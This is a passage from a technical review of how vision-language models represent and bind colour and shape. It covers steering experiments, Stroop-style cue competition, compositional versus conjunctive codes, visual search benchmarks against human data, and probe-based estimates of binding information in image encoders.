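Savietto and colleagues also linked overlapping vectors to errors, but the overlaps were between two objects or two colours. In one task, the models searched up to 40 shapes for a particular combination of colour and shape. Accuracy fell as the most similar of the other objects became more like the target, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. These figures compare groups of pictures, which hides much of the scatter between individual ones. A red circle and a red square are similar in this measure because both are red, so the result concerns interference between different objects, not overlap between one object's colour and its shape.

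In the other task, the models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and chose the one closest to a query colour. The researchers measured confidence by how far the chosen answer's score was above the average score of the other answers. Similarity between the models' colour vectors predicted this confidence better than distance on a standard colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66, but the two measures were about equally good at predicting which square a model would choose. The models' colour vectors are unevenly spaced, with the greens close together, which makes some colours harder to tell apart. Every object was a square, so the task provides no evidence about shape.

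### Side effects of steering

A more direct test is to steer one attribute and then ask about another. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) did this with photographs and found the steering directions differently. They start from a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and calculate how the language model's output would respond to a small change in the object's image tokens. This gives a matrix *J*, a linear approximation of how the model itself answers that question. To steer from yellow to pink, they shift the tokens along *J*ᵀ(*w*ₚᵢₙₖ − *w*ᵧₑₗₗₒ𝓌), where *w* is the vector the model uses to score a word as a possible answer.

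In Qwen3-VL-4B, this method steered colour successfully 83.5% of the time and shape 86.3% of the time, for the four most common values of each. It needed 16 example images per value. Averaging succeeded 39.8% of the time for colour and 35.0% for shape at the same strength, even with 256 images per value. Shape in photographs is therefore not especially hard to steer when the direction comes from how the model itself reads shape. This supports the view that Savietto and colleagues' drawings gave them poor shape directions.

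To measure side effects, de Senneville and colleagues set each steering method to the strength at which it succeeded 40% of the time. Before and after steering, they asked yes-or-no questions about unrelated attributes and asked for the object's name. The rates below are averages over steering colour, material, shape and activity.

| Method | Answers about unrelated attributes that flipped | Object names that changed |
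|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Trained probe | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 4.3% | 8.7% |

Side effects clearly occur, but the differences between methods show that many come from the steering direction rather than the model's encoding. When the same model was steered equally successfully, the best method flipped less than half as many answers as averaging did. Averages and trained probes tend to pick up the object's identity, the most prominent information in the tokens, so a "yellow" direction taken from photographs might partly encode taxis and bananas.

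The remaining 4.3% is hard to interpret. It combines four kinds of attribute, with no separate figure for the effect of colour on shape. Some answers would probably flip after any disturbance of the tokens, because a small change is enough when the model is nearly undecided between yes and no. Still, the figure suggests that any leakage from colour to shape in this model is not large at moderate steering strengths.

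De Senneville and colleagues also checked whether a matrix estimated for one attribute could extract another. Each matrix worked well above chance on every other kind of attribute, so the matrix for questions about colour also carries information about shape. The restriction to colour words comes mostly from a constant term that depends on the question. When the researchers dropped that term, the approximation sometimes answered a question about colour with "taxi". The model itself did not make this mistake, so it evidently keeps colour and shape answers separate without filtering shape out of the information it extracts.

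### When two cues compete for one answer

Some errors look like leakage but arise because two attributes point to different answers. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and they are slower and make more mistakes when the word "red" appears in blue. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave this task to the embedding models CLIP and SigLIP-2 and to six VLMs, using ten colour words in ten inks.

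When a word named a different colour from its ink, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time but the right caption for the ink only 20.0% of the time. SigLIP-2 scored 100% and 5.6% respectively. Both models were perfect when the word and ink matched. The written word therefore distorts how the models read its ink colour, a case of attribute leakage in behaviour.

The cause seems to be reading, though, rather than an overlap between colour and letter shape. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the words into nonsense, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. They also printed the invented word "zarp" in each ink and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose it every time, because it was matching the text in the picture to the text in the caption.

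The VLMs varied more. Asked "What color is the word in this image?", Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, while the version of LLaVA tested gave it in 54.4% of the conflicting pictures. The question is ambiguous, since it could be asking for the colour the word names. When the researchers tried other wordings with Qwen2-VL-7B, its accuracy in naming the ink colour ranged from 24% to 97%, and was highest when they asked for the colour of the letters. Qwen2-VL must therefore have had the ink colour available in nearly all the pictures, including those where it answered with the word.

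Steering CLIP's image vector changed its preferred word in every pair of words tested, but changed its preferred ink in only 36.7% of pairs. The vectors for different inks also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.79. These weak ink directions in CLIP don't show that VLMs code colour weakly, although they seem to conflict with the strong colour steering that Savietto and colleagues achieved. Savietto and colleagues changed all the tokens that a VLM receives, whereas CLIP has to describe the whole picture in one vector. Their photographs also showed an object with one main colour, while the colour here came from letters on a white background.

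Texture and shape can compete too. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an elephant with the surface of a bottle. Among answers that match either one, the "shape bias" is the share that match the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

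People score 96%, CLIP about 60%, and a ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, 22%. The VLMs, which date from 2023 and 2024, scored between 52.9% and 73.8% on multiple-choice questions. A model that answers "bottle" may still have read the elephant's outline correctly, because the question was what the object is, and texture is also evidence about that.

The study also suggests that the choice between shape and texture happens in the language model. VLMs' shape biases ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above those of their own image encoders, so the encoders must pass on some information about both cues. In the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, nearly all the confidence went to a single answer. The two most likely answers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The two would probably appear together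 more often if the cues had blended into one signal.

Instructions had a limited effect on whether models relied on shape or texture. By changing only the prompt, the researchers could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%. It was easier to push models towards texture than further towards shape. People also have limited control over this, and still chose the shape about 70% of the time when told to ignore it.

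When instructions don't say which attribute to use, VLMs also tend to favour shape over colour. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, showed three commercial models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. Overall, the models were more likely to call it a dax. This preference was usually stronger with pictures than with written descriptions, though the opposite was true for two of the models when they had to pick the odd one out. A model can rely more on shape in this way even if it reads both attributes perfectly.

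### How a question changes the image tokens

The question can also change the image tokens themselves, which were fixed in the competition described so far. This requires the text to come before the image, because image tokens can't attend to later positions. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the text first when studying Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

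They computed a direction for each colour and shape by averaging, much as Savietto and colleagues did, but separately for each layer of the language model. Then they measured how far an object's tokens extended along the directions for its own attributes. After the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image", the tokens extended further along the direction for the object's true shape than after a neutral description of the picture, but changed little along the direction for its colour. After an instruction to focus on colour, they extended further along the colour direction and changed little along the shape direction.

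In Qwen2.5-VL, the true shape was stronger and the true colour weaker after the instruction about shape than after the one about colour. Shapes missing from the picture also became weaker, so the model was distinguishing more sharply between shapes, not just adding "shape" in general. The effect on shape was larger than the effect on colour. When Song and colleagues compared 36 pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more of the similarity between them than colour did, even after a question about colour.

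The amount of shape information in a token can therefore depend on whether someone asked about colour first, but the cause is the question, not the object's colour. The result fits the separate codes that Savietto and colleagues found, because if colour and shape shared the same directions, it would be difficult to strengthen one while leaving the other almost unchanged.

The question can also single out an object. In pictures with several shapes, Song and colleagues asked what was to the left or right of a blue square. From the middle layers onwards, a probe could identify which object the question referred to, and in later layers that object's colour and shape both became stronger. Adding the "referred to" direction to the tokens of a blue cross could make Qwen2.5-VL count it among the green shapes. The model may have counted the cross because it was treating it as relevant, not because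 it saw it as green, so a wrong count does not prove that the model got the colour wrong.

To test whether the late changes matter, the researchers froze the tokens of the relevant object from a chosen layer onwards. This weakened the model's preference for the right colour or shape over that of the other object, whichever layer they started from. Freezing also stops every other change at those tokens, so it can't isolate the effect of strengthening colour or shape. The researchers also added colour and shape directions by hand, which shifted the model's preference much more at the relevant object than at the other one.

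### How training data can create leakage

A model can learn to treat colour as evidence of shape even if the two start out with separate codes. If most blue objects in the training pictures are cubes, guessing "cube" for a blue object with an unclear outline will usually be right, so training favours adding a small blue component to the direction the model uses to detect cubes. When the model is later shown a blue cylinder, that component pushes it towards answering "cube".

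Johnson and colleagues built CoGenT, a version of CLEVR that deliberately ties colour to shape. In the training pictures, cubes have one set of colours and cylinders another. The two shapes swap sets at test time, so any link a network has learned between colour and shape works against it. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the networks of the time struggled to recognise new combinations of attributes.

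That result is now mainly of historical interest. The networks used image features from a classifier pretrained on photographs, but they learned to answer questions only from CoGenT's training pictures, where no cube had any of the cylinders' colours. Today's VLMs learn from enormous collections of photographs and drawings, which must include many blue cylinders. Weaker links between colour and shape remain, because bananas are mostly yellow and stop signs mostly red. Li and colleagues test such links in current models with pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colours, but they ask for the object's colour. A test equivalent to CoGenT would ask for the shape of objects with misleading colours.

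De Senneville and colleagues came across a small effect of colour on naming. When they asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects that were labelled as orange but were not oranges, it answered "orange" 4% of the time, while their linear approximation did so 20% of the time. They attribute this to the word's two meanings sharing one token, so it is a link in the vocabulary and not evidence that orange things look round to the model. The results also show that a linear approximation can have more leakage than the model it describes.

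### What linear tests could miss

Separate directions for colour and shape make a large, consistent leak from colour to shape unlikely in the image tokens of simple drawings. They are weaker evidence about how the language model detects shape from those tokens. Blue and cube can have perpendicular codes while the language model detects cubes along a direction that includes some blue, as a network trained on CoGenT might. Averaged vectors describe how the tokens vary, so they would not reveal this. The steering test would reveal it if researchers changed only the colour and then asked about the shape. Savietto and colleagues did not ask about shape, and de Senneville and colleagues did not report results for that combination separately.

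Averaging can also hide effects that occur only under certain conditions. A vector for "red square" averaged over 81 positions won't show a distortion that occurs only near the edge of the picture or when the square is small. An average over six strong colours on white also wouldn't reveal much about objects that barely stand out from their background. A model might misread the shape of a pale yellow star on white just because its outline is fainter than a blue star's. Colour would then leak into the model's answers about shape even if the codes for yellow and star were perfectly separate.

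Savietto and colleagues examined the tokens only as they enter the language model, so they could not detect any mixing in later layers. Song and colleagues followed colour and shape through those layers, but they too relied on linear directions, and some of the information a model uses may not lie along any single direction. De Senneville and colleagues found five attributes that Qwen3-VL-4B classified correctly at least 93% of the time, while no linear method they tried exceeded 67%. Three concerned people, such as whether someone was laughing, and averaging over the whole person may have diluted the few tokens that mattered. The other two were "pale blue" and "bright blue". Savietto and colleagues used only one shade of each of their six colours, so their comparison of colour with shape would not have detected an effect that depended on how pale or bright an object was.

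## Why objects that share a colour or a shape interfere with one another

Savietto and colleagues found separate directions for colour and shape, which let a model reuse its code for red on any red object. But that code doesn't by itself record which object is red, so the model can attach the colour to the wrong object when a picture contains more than one. Several psychologists and computer scientists think this is why VLMs confuse objects, and that the risk is greatest when the objects are partly alike.

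### Two codes for a coloured shape

A compositional code represents a red square as *r* + *s*, while a conjunctive code gives red squares a vector of their own. With six colours and six shapes, a compositional code needs 12 vectors and a conjunctive code needs 36. If the objects also come in six sizes, the numbers rise to 18 and 216.

A compositional code runs into trouble when a model adds up the vectors for everything in a picture. For a red square and a blue circle, the total is

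(*r* + *s*) + (*b* + *c*)

For a blue square and a red circle, it is

(*b* + *s*) + (*r* + *c*)

The two totals are equal because the order of addition makes no difference. Either total is enough to identify red, blue, a square and a circle in the picture, but not which colour belongs to which shape. If the two pictures are equally likely, telling them apart takes one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the sum has lost that bit. Three objects with different colours and shapes allow six pairings, so the loss grows to about 2.6 bits.

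A conjunctive code keeps the bit, since the vectors for "red square" and "blue circle" add up to something different from the vectors for "blue square" and "red circle". A model can also keep it by multiplying the colour and shape vectors of each object before adding the objects together. Suppose the colour vectors are (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, and the shape vectors are (1, 0) for square and (0, 1) for circle. Multiplying each colour number by each shape number gives a grid for each object. The grids for a red square and a blue circle add up to this:

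| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

For a blue square and a red circle, the ones and zeros in the grid swap places. To find the colour of the square when the scene has a red square and a blue circle, the model multiplies the grid by the square vector, which gives *r*(*s*·*s*) + *b*(*c*·*s*). If the shape vectors have length one and are at right angles, the result is exactly *r*. If they have length one but overlap, with *c*·*s* equal to 0.3, the result is *r* + 0.3*b*, which is mostly red with some blue mixed in. Multiplication therefore preserves the pairing while reusing the same colour and shape vectors, but it takes more numbers and leaves some interference when the vectors overlap.

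### From reusable codes to interference

In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that a mind or model that generalises well will reuse the same codes for different objects, so the objects in a scene have to share them. A single parallel pass then can't keep the objects apart, and errors increase with the number of objects and with how much they have in common. They expect the same pattern in VLMs of any size.

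A compositional code clearly helps a model generalise, because anything it learns about red things applies at once to a red shape it has never seen. But a model doesn't have to reuse codes for everything. Frankland and colleagues expect frequent combinations to acquire their own codes, which is how they explain people's ability to spot a face in a crowd. A VLM could likewise have a dedicated code for a red stop sign. The argument is therefore strongest for arbitrary combinations, such as coloured letters.

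It is less clear whether objects in a VLM share codes in a harmful way. The vector for red may be the same everywhere, but the image tokens that contain it are separate. One token can hold *r* + *s* and another *b* + *c*, which keeps each colour paired with its shape until the model combines the tokens.

The lost bit also can't explain why objects that share a colour or a shape interfere with one another. A red square and a red circle can swap colours without changing the picture, so there is no pairing to lose. The difficulty arises when the model has to find one object by its attributes. Suppose a query for a green L combines green and L, and each matching attribute adds 3 to a token's score. Self-attention exponentiates the scores, so the green L gets a weight of e⁶, or about 403. A letter that matches in one attribute gets e³, or about 20, and a letter that matches in neither gets 1.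 Among 49 red Ts, the green L receives 89% of the attention. Among 49 letters that are either red Ls or green Ts, it receives only 29%, so most of what the query retrieves comes from the wrong letters.

With a conjunctive code, the red Ls and green Ts would match no better than the red Ts, and the green L would get 89% of the attention in both pictures. But the 3 is arbitrary, and doubling it raises the 29% to 89%. Reusing codes makes interference possible, but how much occurs depends on how sharply attention separates a full match from a partial one.

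Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, give the most exact account of why a model might not be able to sharpen this distinction without a cost. They imagine a model that sees *n* items and then a probe identical to one of them, and has to pick out the match. The model has a limited resolution, meaning that it treats every item within a certain distance of the probe as equally similar and every item beyond it as completely different. Let *b* be the chance that a random item falls within that distance. If *k* of the other items do, the model has to guess among *k* + 1. Averaged over *k*, its chance of success is

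(1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*nb*)

When *b* is one half, the success rate is 75% for two items, 47% for four and 25% for eight. For large *n* the rate is roughly 1/(*nb*), so doubling the number of items roughly halves it.

A model could avoid this by making *b* very small, but it would then fail at judging which of two items is closer to a new probe. If the items are evenly spread, its success rate at that task is 1/2 + *b* − *b*², which is at chance when *b* is zero and peaks at 75% when *b* is one half. Nurisso and colleagues also trained an image classifier to identify bird species and to judge how closely two species are related. The more weight they gave to relatedness, the worse the classifier became at identification.

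The formula describes confusion between similar items rather than misbinding, because it treats each item as a single point with no separate colour and shape. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes non-compositional representations. The trade-off also depends on limited resolution. If similarity fell steeply with distance and a model could compute it with perfect precision, the model could do both tasks almost perfectly. Nurisso and colleagues tested two VLMs by asking which of four black shapes was closest to a red cross, so the test measured spatial resolution and not the pairing of colours with shapes.

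Frankland, Webb and Cohen modelled binding with a Hopfield network in an earlier version of *No Coincidence, George*. This is a simple memory that stores associations by adding products of vectors into one shared set of weights, much like the grid above. When it stored the colours and positions of squares in a display, it began to fail at three or four squares, as people do. A Hopfield network with *N* units can hold about *N*/(2 log₂ *N*) patterns, which is 16 for 256 units and about 170 for 4,096. Frankland and colleagues argue that efficient codes are short, which keeps the capacity low, but the vectors in VLMs commonly contain thousands of numbers. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a VLM to fail at five objects.

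### Search, scene description and counting in 2024

Campbell and colleagues were the first to test the argument systematically on VLMs. They also reasoned in reverse that if VLMs make binding errors, they must have compositional codes, since a conjunctive code would produce no interference. This inference holds only if the errors are binding errors, and each of their three main tasks leaves some doubt about that.

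In the first task, visual search, GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for a target among 4 to 50 other objects, in sets of 1,000 pictures, half of which contained the target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were right every time. In the conjunctive search, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The same happened in CLEVR-style 3D scenes, where the target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes.

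The number of objects alone can't explain this, because the models handled 50 red circles without difficulty. But the easy search required only colour, while the hard one required both colour and shape. There was no search by shape alone, so the models might just have struggled to tell an L from a T in a crowded picture. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *I Spy With My Model's Eye* that the two kinds of search were not properly matched. This objection is weaker for the 3D scenes, because a sphere and a cube are easier to tell apart than an L and a T, but it still applies.

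Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people who must answer quickly and can't inspect objects one at a time. But their prompts told the models to describe every shape and its colour before answering, and a person writing such a list would have plenty of time to look at each object. The models' errors therefore suggest that writing a list doesn't guarantee a separate look at each object. They are weaker evidence about what a model can do in a single pass.

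The second task tested shared attributes more directly by asking the models to list all the objects in a scene of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 3D objects. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one attribute and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that binds their features wrongly might report a yellow X. In an additive code, these three objects have the same total as a yellow X and two green triangles. Errors increased with the number of triplets and with the number of objects.

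The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many different colours and shapes appeared in a scene. Scenes with many triplets therefore contained more repetition, which makes it harder to keep track of which objects are already on the list. They measured error by the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, so the measure also included omissions and misread shapes. Counting how often the models reported the objects that misbinding would produce, such as the yellow X, would have been more convincing.

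In the counting task, pictures contained 1 to 20 objects. The models were very accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worst when all the objects were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied. Campbell and colleagues take this as further evidence of interference, since identical objects share both colour and shape.

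Identical objects can't produce misbinding, however. If ten red squares swap colours, the result is still ten red squares. The errors more likely come from a failure to tell the objects apart, which leads a model to count one square twice or merge two neighbours. The prompt may have made this worse because it required the models to describe each object before giving the total, and ten descriptions that all read "red square" don't indicate which square comes next. Overlapping codes could still cause the errors, but they would do so by making the objects harder to separate rather than by mispairing their attributes.

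### Similarity and attention inside the model

Campbell and colleagues couldn't examine the internal vectors of the commercial models they tested. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined those of open models in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They used pictures of a single letter (L, T, H or E) in red, green, blue or purple, and placed each of the 16 combinations in 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the vectors at the letter's position, then measured how similar the averages were for every pair of combinations.

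A compositional code should make a red L fairly similar to a red T and to a blue L, but not to a blue T. A conjunctive code should make the red L equally different from all three. The table shows how closely each model's similarities matched these two patterns.

| Model | Correlation with compositional pattern | Correlation with conjunctive pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
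| Gemma 3 12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The ideal compositional and conjunctive patterns resemble each other, because in both of them every combination is identical to itself. If the comparison includes those cases and counts a shared attribute as half similarity, a perfectly compositional code would correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, the same as Qwen2.5-VL. The 0.63 therefore need not mean that Qwen2.5-VL's code is partly conjunctive, since its results are about what a compositional code would produce. They also agree with the groups of similarities that Savietto and colleagues found with flat shapes. Gemma 3 fits both patterns less well.

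Even with a correlation of 0.93, a token might hold *r* + *s* plus a small component specific to red squares, which would hardly change the overall pattern but could preserve the pairing. Each picture also contained only one letter, so the results show that the model reuses its codes but not what happens to those codes when other objects appear.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then examined attention in pictures containing 50 objects each. One object was the target, and the rest were split about equally among objects with the target's colour, objects with its shape, and objects with neither. When Qwen2.5-VL searched for the target, it attended more to objects that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. The researchers conclude that binding errors come from this kind of interference.

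Attending to look-alikes can help a search. Someone looking for a green L has good reason to check the green letters and ignore the red Ts. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people did this when searching for a yellow square. The task was harder when the other objects were all yellow circles and blue squares than when some were blue circles. The blue circles made the display more varied, but they also reduced the number of yellow objects. People could ignore everything blue and check only the few yellow objects, a strategy psychologists call subset search.

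Haputhanthri and colleagues averaged attention over pictures without checking whether the model attended more to the other objects when it answered wrongly, so they didn't show that this attention was harmful. They found that it fell after they trained the model to point to objects one at a time, but the training changed other things as well. Savietto and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the most similar of the other objects became more like the target. This ties look-alikes to errors more directly, but it doesn't show whether misdirected attention was the reason.

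### What later search studies add

Burden and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B which quarter of a picture contained a target digit, either a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. There were up to 99 other digits, and all the digits were randomly rotated. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time however many digits there were. When the target had a unique combination of colour and shape, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the number of digits rose. But it fell about as much when all the digits were the same colour and only shape distinguished the target.

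A drop in accuracy as objects are added is thus not a reliable sign that a model has trouble pairing colour with shape. Another of their tasks showed circles of one colour and asked for the largest, so the model had to compare sizes but did not have to pair attributes. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 83% when the target was much larger than the rest, but when the difference was slight, it averaged 43% and fell as circles were added.

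Burden and colleagues also found signs that combining colour and shape is a separate difficulty. The probes they trained on the layers of Llama 3.2 90B needed much deeper layers for search by colour and shape together than for search by shape alone. Training GPT-4o on digits of a single colour improved its search for a T among Ls, but not its search for a combination of colour and shape.

Zhang and colleagues made the matched comparison that was missing in 2024. They showed the same pictures, with 4 to 256 objects, to 1,250 people and three small Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. The models answered without reasoning first. They erred on fewer than 5% of pictures when colour alone identified the target, a yellow square, and were also highly accurate when shape alone did. When they needed both colour and shape, and the other objects were of three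 kinds, their error rate reached 40% to 50% in the largest displays, close to guessing. Combining colour and shape must have added to the difficulty, because the models could handle the same colours and shapes separately.

Adding blue circles, which had helped people, made the models worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, with only one pass, couldn't filter out the blue objects and then check the yellow ones. An additive code could also explain the result. If a picture contains only yellow circles and blue squares, it has as many yellow objects as circles. A yellow square breaks that equality, so a sufficiently precise sum would reveal it. Once there are blue circles too, the two counts can differ even without a yellow square. A yellow circle and a blue square have the same total as a yellow square and a blue circle, so the sum may not show whether a yellow square is present.

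The models' mistakes partly fit this account. In the largest displays of yellow circles and blue squares, they missed a yellow square at most 9% of the time but reported one that wasn't there more than half the time. With the blue circles added, they also tended to answer "present". Illusory conjunctions would produce this kind of false alarm. But when the search also involved surface texture, the models missed up to 79% of the targets in 3D scenes and almost never gave a false alarm. They also missed about half the targets in the largest displays when texture was the only difference. In hard searches, they often seem to give the same answer whether or not the target is there. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency in weaker models, which often answer "false" by default and so appear accurate when the target is absent.

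The similarities between models and people also have a simpler explanation. Across the 18 types of display, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the correlation mainly to how similar the target was to the other objects and how varied those objects were. These factors make a search harder for almost any system, so a shared pattern of difficulty doesn't show that people and VLMs have the same binding problem.

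The strongest models in these studies can mostly handle the classic conjunctive search, at least in displays of up to 32 letters. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked six versions of models from Anthropic and OpenAI whether a picture of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. All six were perfect at every size when the task was to find a red T among only black Ts. The table shows their accuracy on the conjunctive search with 32 letters.

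| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 50% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Optional, very little used | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 98% |

Reasoning was neither sufficient nor clearly necessary for high accuracy. The reasoning model o4-mini did barely better than chance, while Sonnet 4.6 was right nine times out of ten without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet gave only four more correct answers, as each figure comes from just 50 pictures. GPT-4o and o4-mini almost never reported a target that wasn't there, so almost all their errors were misses, which look more like failures to find the T than like illusory conjunctions.

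The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is the most direct test of the claim that a single pass can't keep objects apart. Opus could decide how much to reason, and it typically produced about five tokens per picture, too few to go through 32 letters one by one. It must have found nearly all the targets by processing the letters in parallel or in some other way that left no written trace. A single pass therefore doesn't always limit a model to a few objects. There may still be a higher limit, because Wick's largest displays were far smaller than the 256-object pictures that Zhang and colleagues gave to much weaker models. None of these studies includes a newer model such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

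GPT-5.5 did use more reasoning tokens on larger displays. When the red T was present, each additional letter added about 5 tokens in the conjunctive search and almost none in the search by colour, which resembles the extra time that people need. To check whether the small letters were just hard to read, Wick blurred them, and both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still found the target. At 32 letters, GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on moderately blurred letters than on sharp ones, so the extra tokens were probably not due to poor legibility.

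GPT-5.5 also reasoned more as letters were added when it didn't have to combine colour with shape. When all the letters were black and the target was a T among Ls, its reasoning on pictures without a T rose from about 80 tokens for four letters to 422 for 32. Opus used three or four tokens however many letters there were, and was always right. Both models could also count up to four Ts among as many as 32 letters. Opus was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. This test was easier than Campbell and colleagues', which used pictures of up to 20 objects, but the models seldom miscounted even though the Ts were identical.

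Opus's worst result came in a search that required no binding. Wick asked it whether there was a tilted bar in pictures of upright bars, and it wrongly said yes in 49 of 100 cases. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the same pictures but used much more reasoning than when it looked for an upright bar among tilted ones. The question's mention of a tilted bar may have influenced Opus. Misbinding can't have been the cause, since no bar in those pictures had a tilt that could be transferred to another.

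## How much of the colour–shape pairing the image encoder records

Accuracy on search tasks depends on both the image encoder and the language model, so it can't show which of them lost a pairing. Huang and colleagues examined the encoder alone and measured how much information, in bits, its vectors contain about the objects in a scene.

### Binding information

They describe each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code *F* records which colours and shapes appear anywhere in the scene, and the object code *O* records which combinations appear. With two colours and two shapes, each list has four entries:

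| Scene | *F* (red, blue, square, circle) | *O* (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Red circle and blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Red square and red circle | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The first two scenes have the same feature code, so only the object code tells them apart.

Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a set of vectors *Z* as

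*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the object code before anyone looks at the vectors, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who reads them perfectly. If every scene contains two different objects and the six possible scenes are equally likely, *H*(*O*) is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

This measure gives credit for more than pairing. In the example, the feature code alone identifies four of the six scenes and leaves a choice between two for the others, which is a third of a bit on average. An encoder that recorded the feature code perfectly and nothing else would have 2.25 bits of binding information, 87% of the maximum, without recording which colour goes with which shape. Huang and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which subtracts what the vectors reveal about the features:

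*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

The subtraction works because the object code determines the feature code. On this measure, the encoder in the example scores zero and a perfect encoder scores 0.33 bits. Either measure can be expressed as a percentage of its maximum.

Even the second measure includes errors other than misbinding. If an encoder fails to record a red square in a scene with other red objects and other squares, the feature code is still correct but the object code is wrong, so the omission counts as lost binding information. The object code also does not count repeated objects, so adding a second red square to a scene leaves it unchanged.

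### What a probe's loss shows

Researchers can't compute *H*(*O* | *Z*) directly, so they train a probe to assign probabilities to the possible object codes. Its expected loss is

loss = *H*(*O* | *Z*) + *D*

where *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. Subtracting the loss from *H*(*O*) therefore gives a lower limit on the binding information.

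The estimate for the second measure can be too high or too low. It also includes the loss of a probe for the feature code, with the opposite sign, so a poor feature probe makes the encoder look better at pairing than it is. In the main experiment the feature loss was between 1.2 and 1.6 bits, and the overestimate can't be larger than that loss.

Huang and colleagues compared four kinds of probe:

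- A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.
- A quadratic probe does the same with products of pairs of numbers, so its score is *x*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*.
- A deep probe is a neural network with four layers of 1,024 units, which can in principle detect more complicated patterns.
- An attention probe reads many vectors at once. It compares a learned query with every spatial token, takes a weighted average of the tokens, and applies a quadratic probe to the result.

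They also prove that no layer of an encoder can contain more binding information than the layer before it. All of that information is already in the picture. An encoder can make it easier to extract, so how much a probe recovers depends on the kind of probe.

### Eighteen objects in one picture

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. For each drawing, software picked six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random positions without overlap. Every chosen colour and shape appeared at least once. The probes were trained on 39,200 drawings and tested on 9,800 new ones, whose selections of colours and shapes did not occur in training. The test set had 131 of these selections, each with about 8 billion possible sets of objects. *H*(*O*) is therefore 39.9 bits, of which the feature code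 accounts for 7.0.

No probe could learn a separate probability for each of these object codes, so Huang and colleagues trained one probe for each possible object. They gave each probe the true answers for the objects before its own in a fixed order, then added up the losses. The earlier answers help because every drawing has exactly 18 objects. Without them, the quadratic probe's total loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

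| Probe | Vectors | Loss (bits) | Binding information | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 34.2 | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 22.0 | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Deep | Summary token | 20.6 | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Attention | Spatial tokens | 3.1 | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

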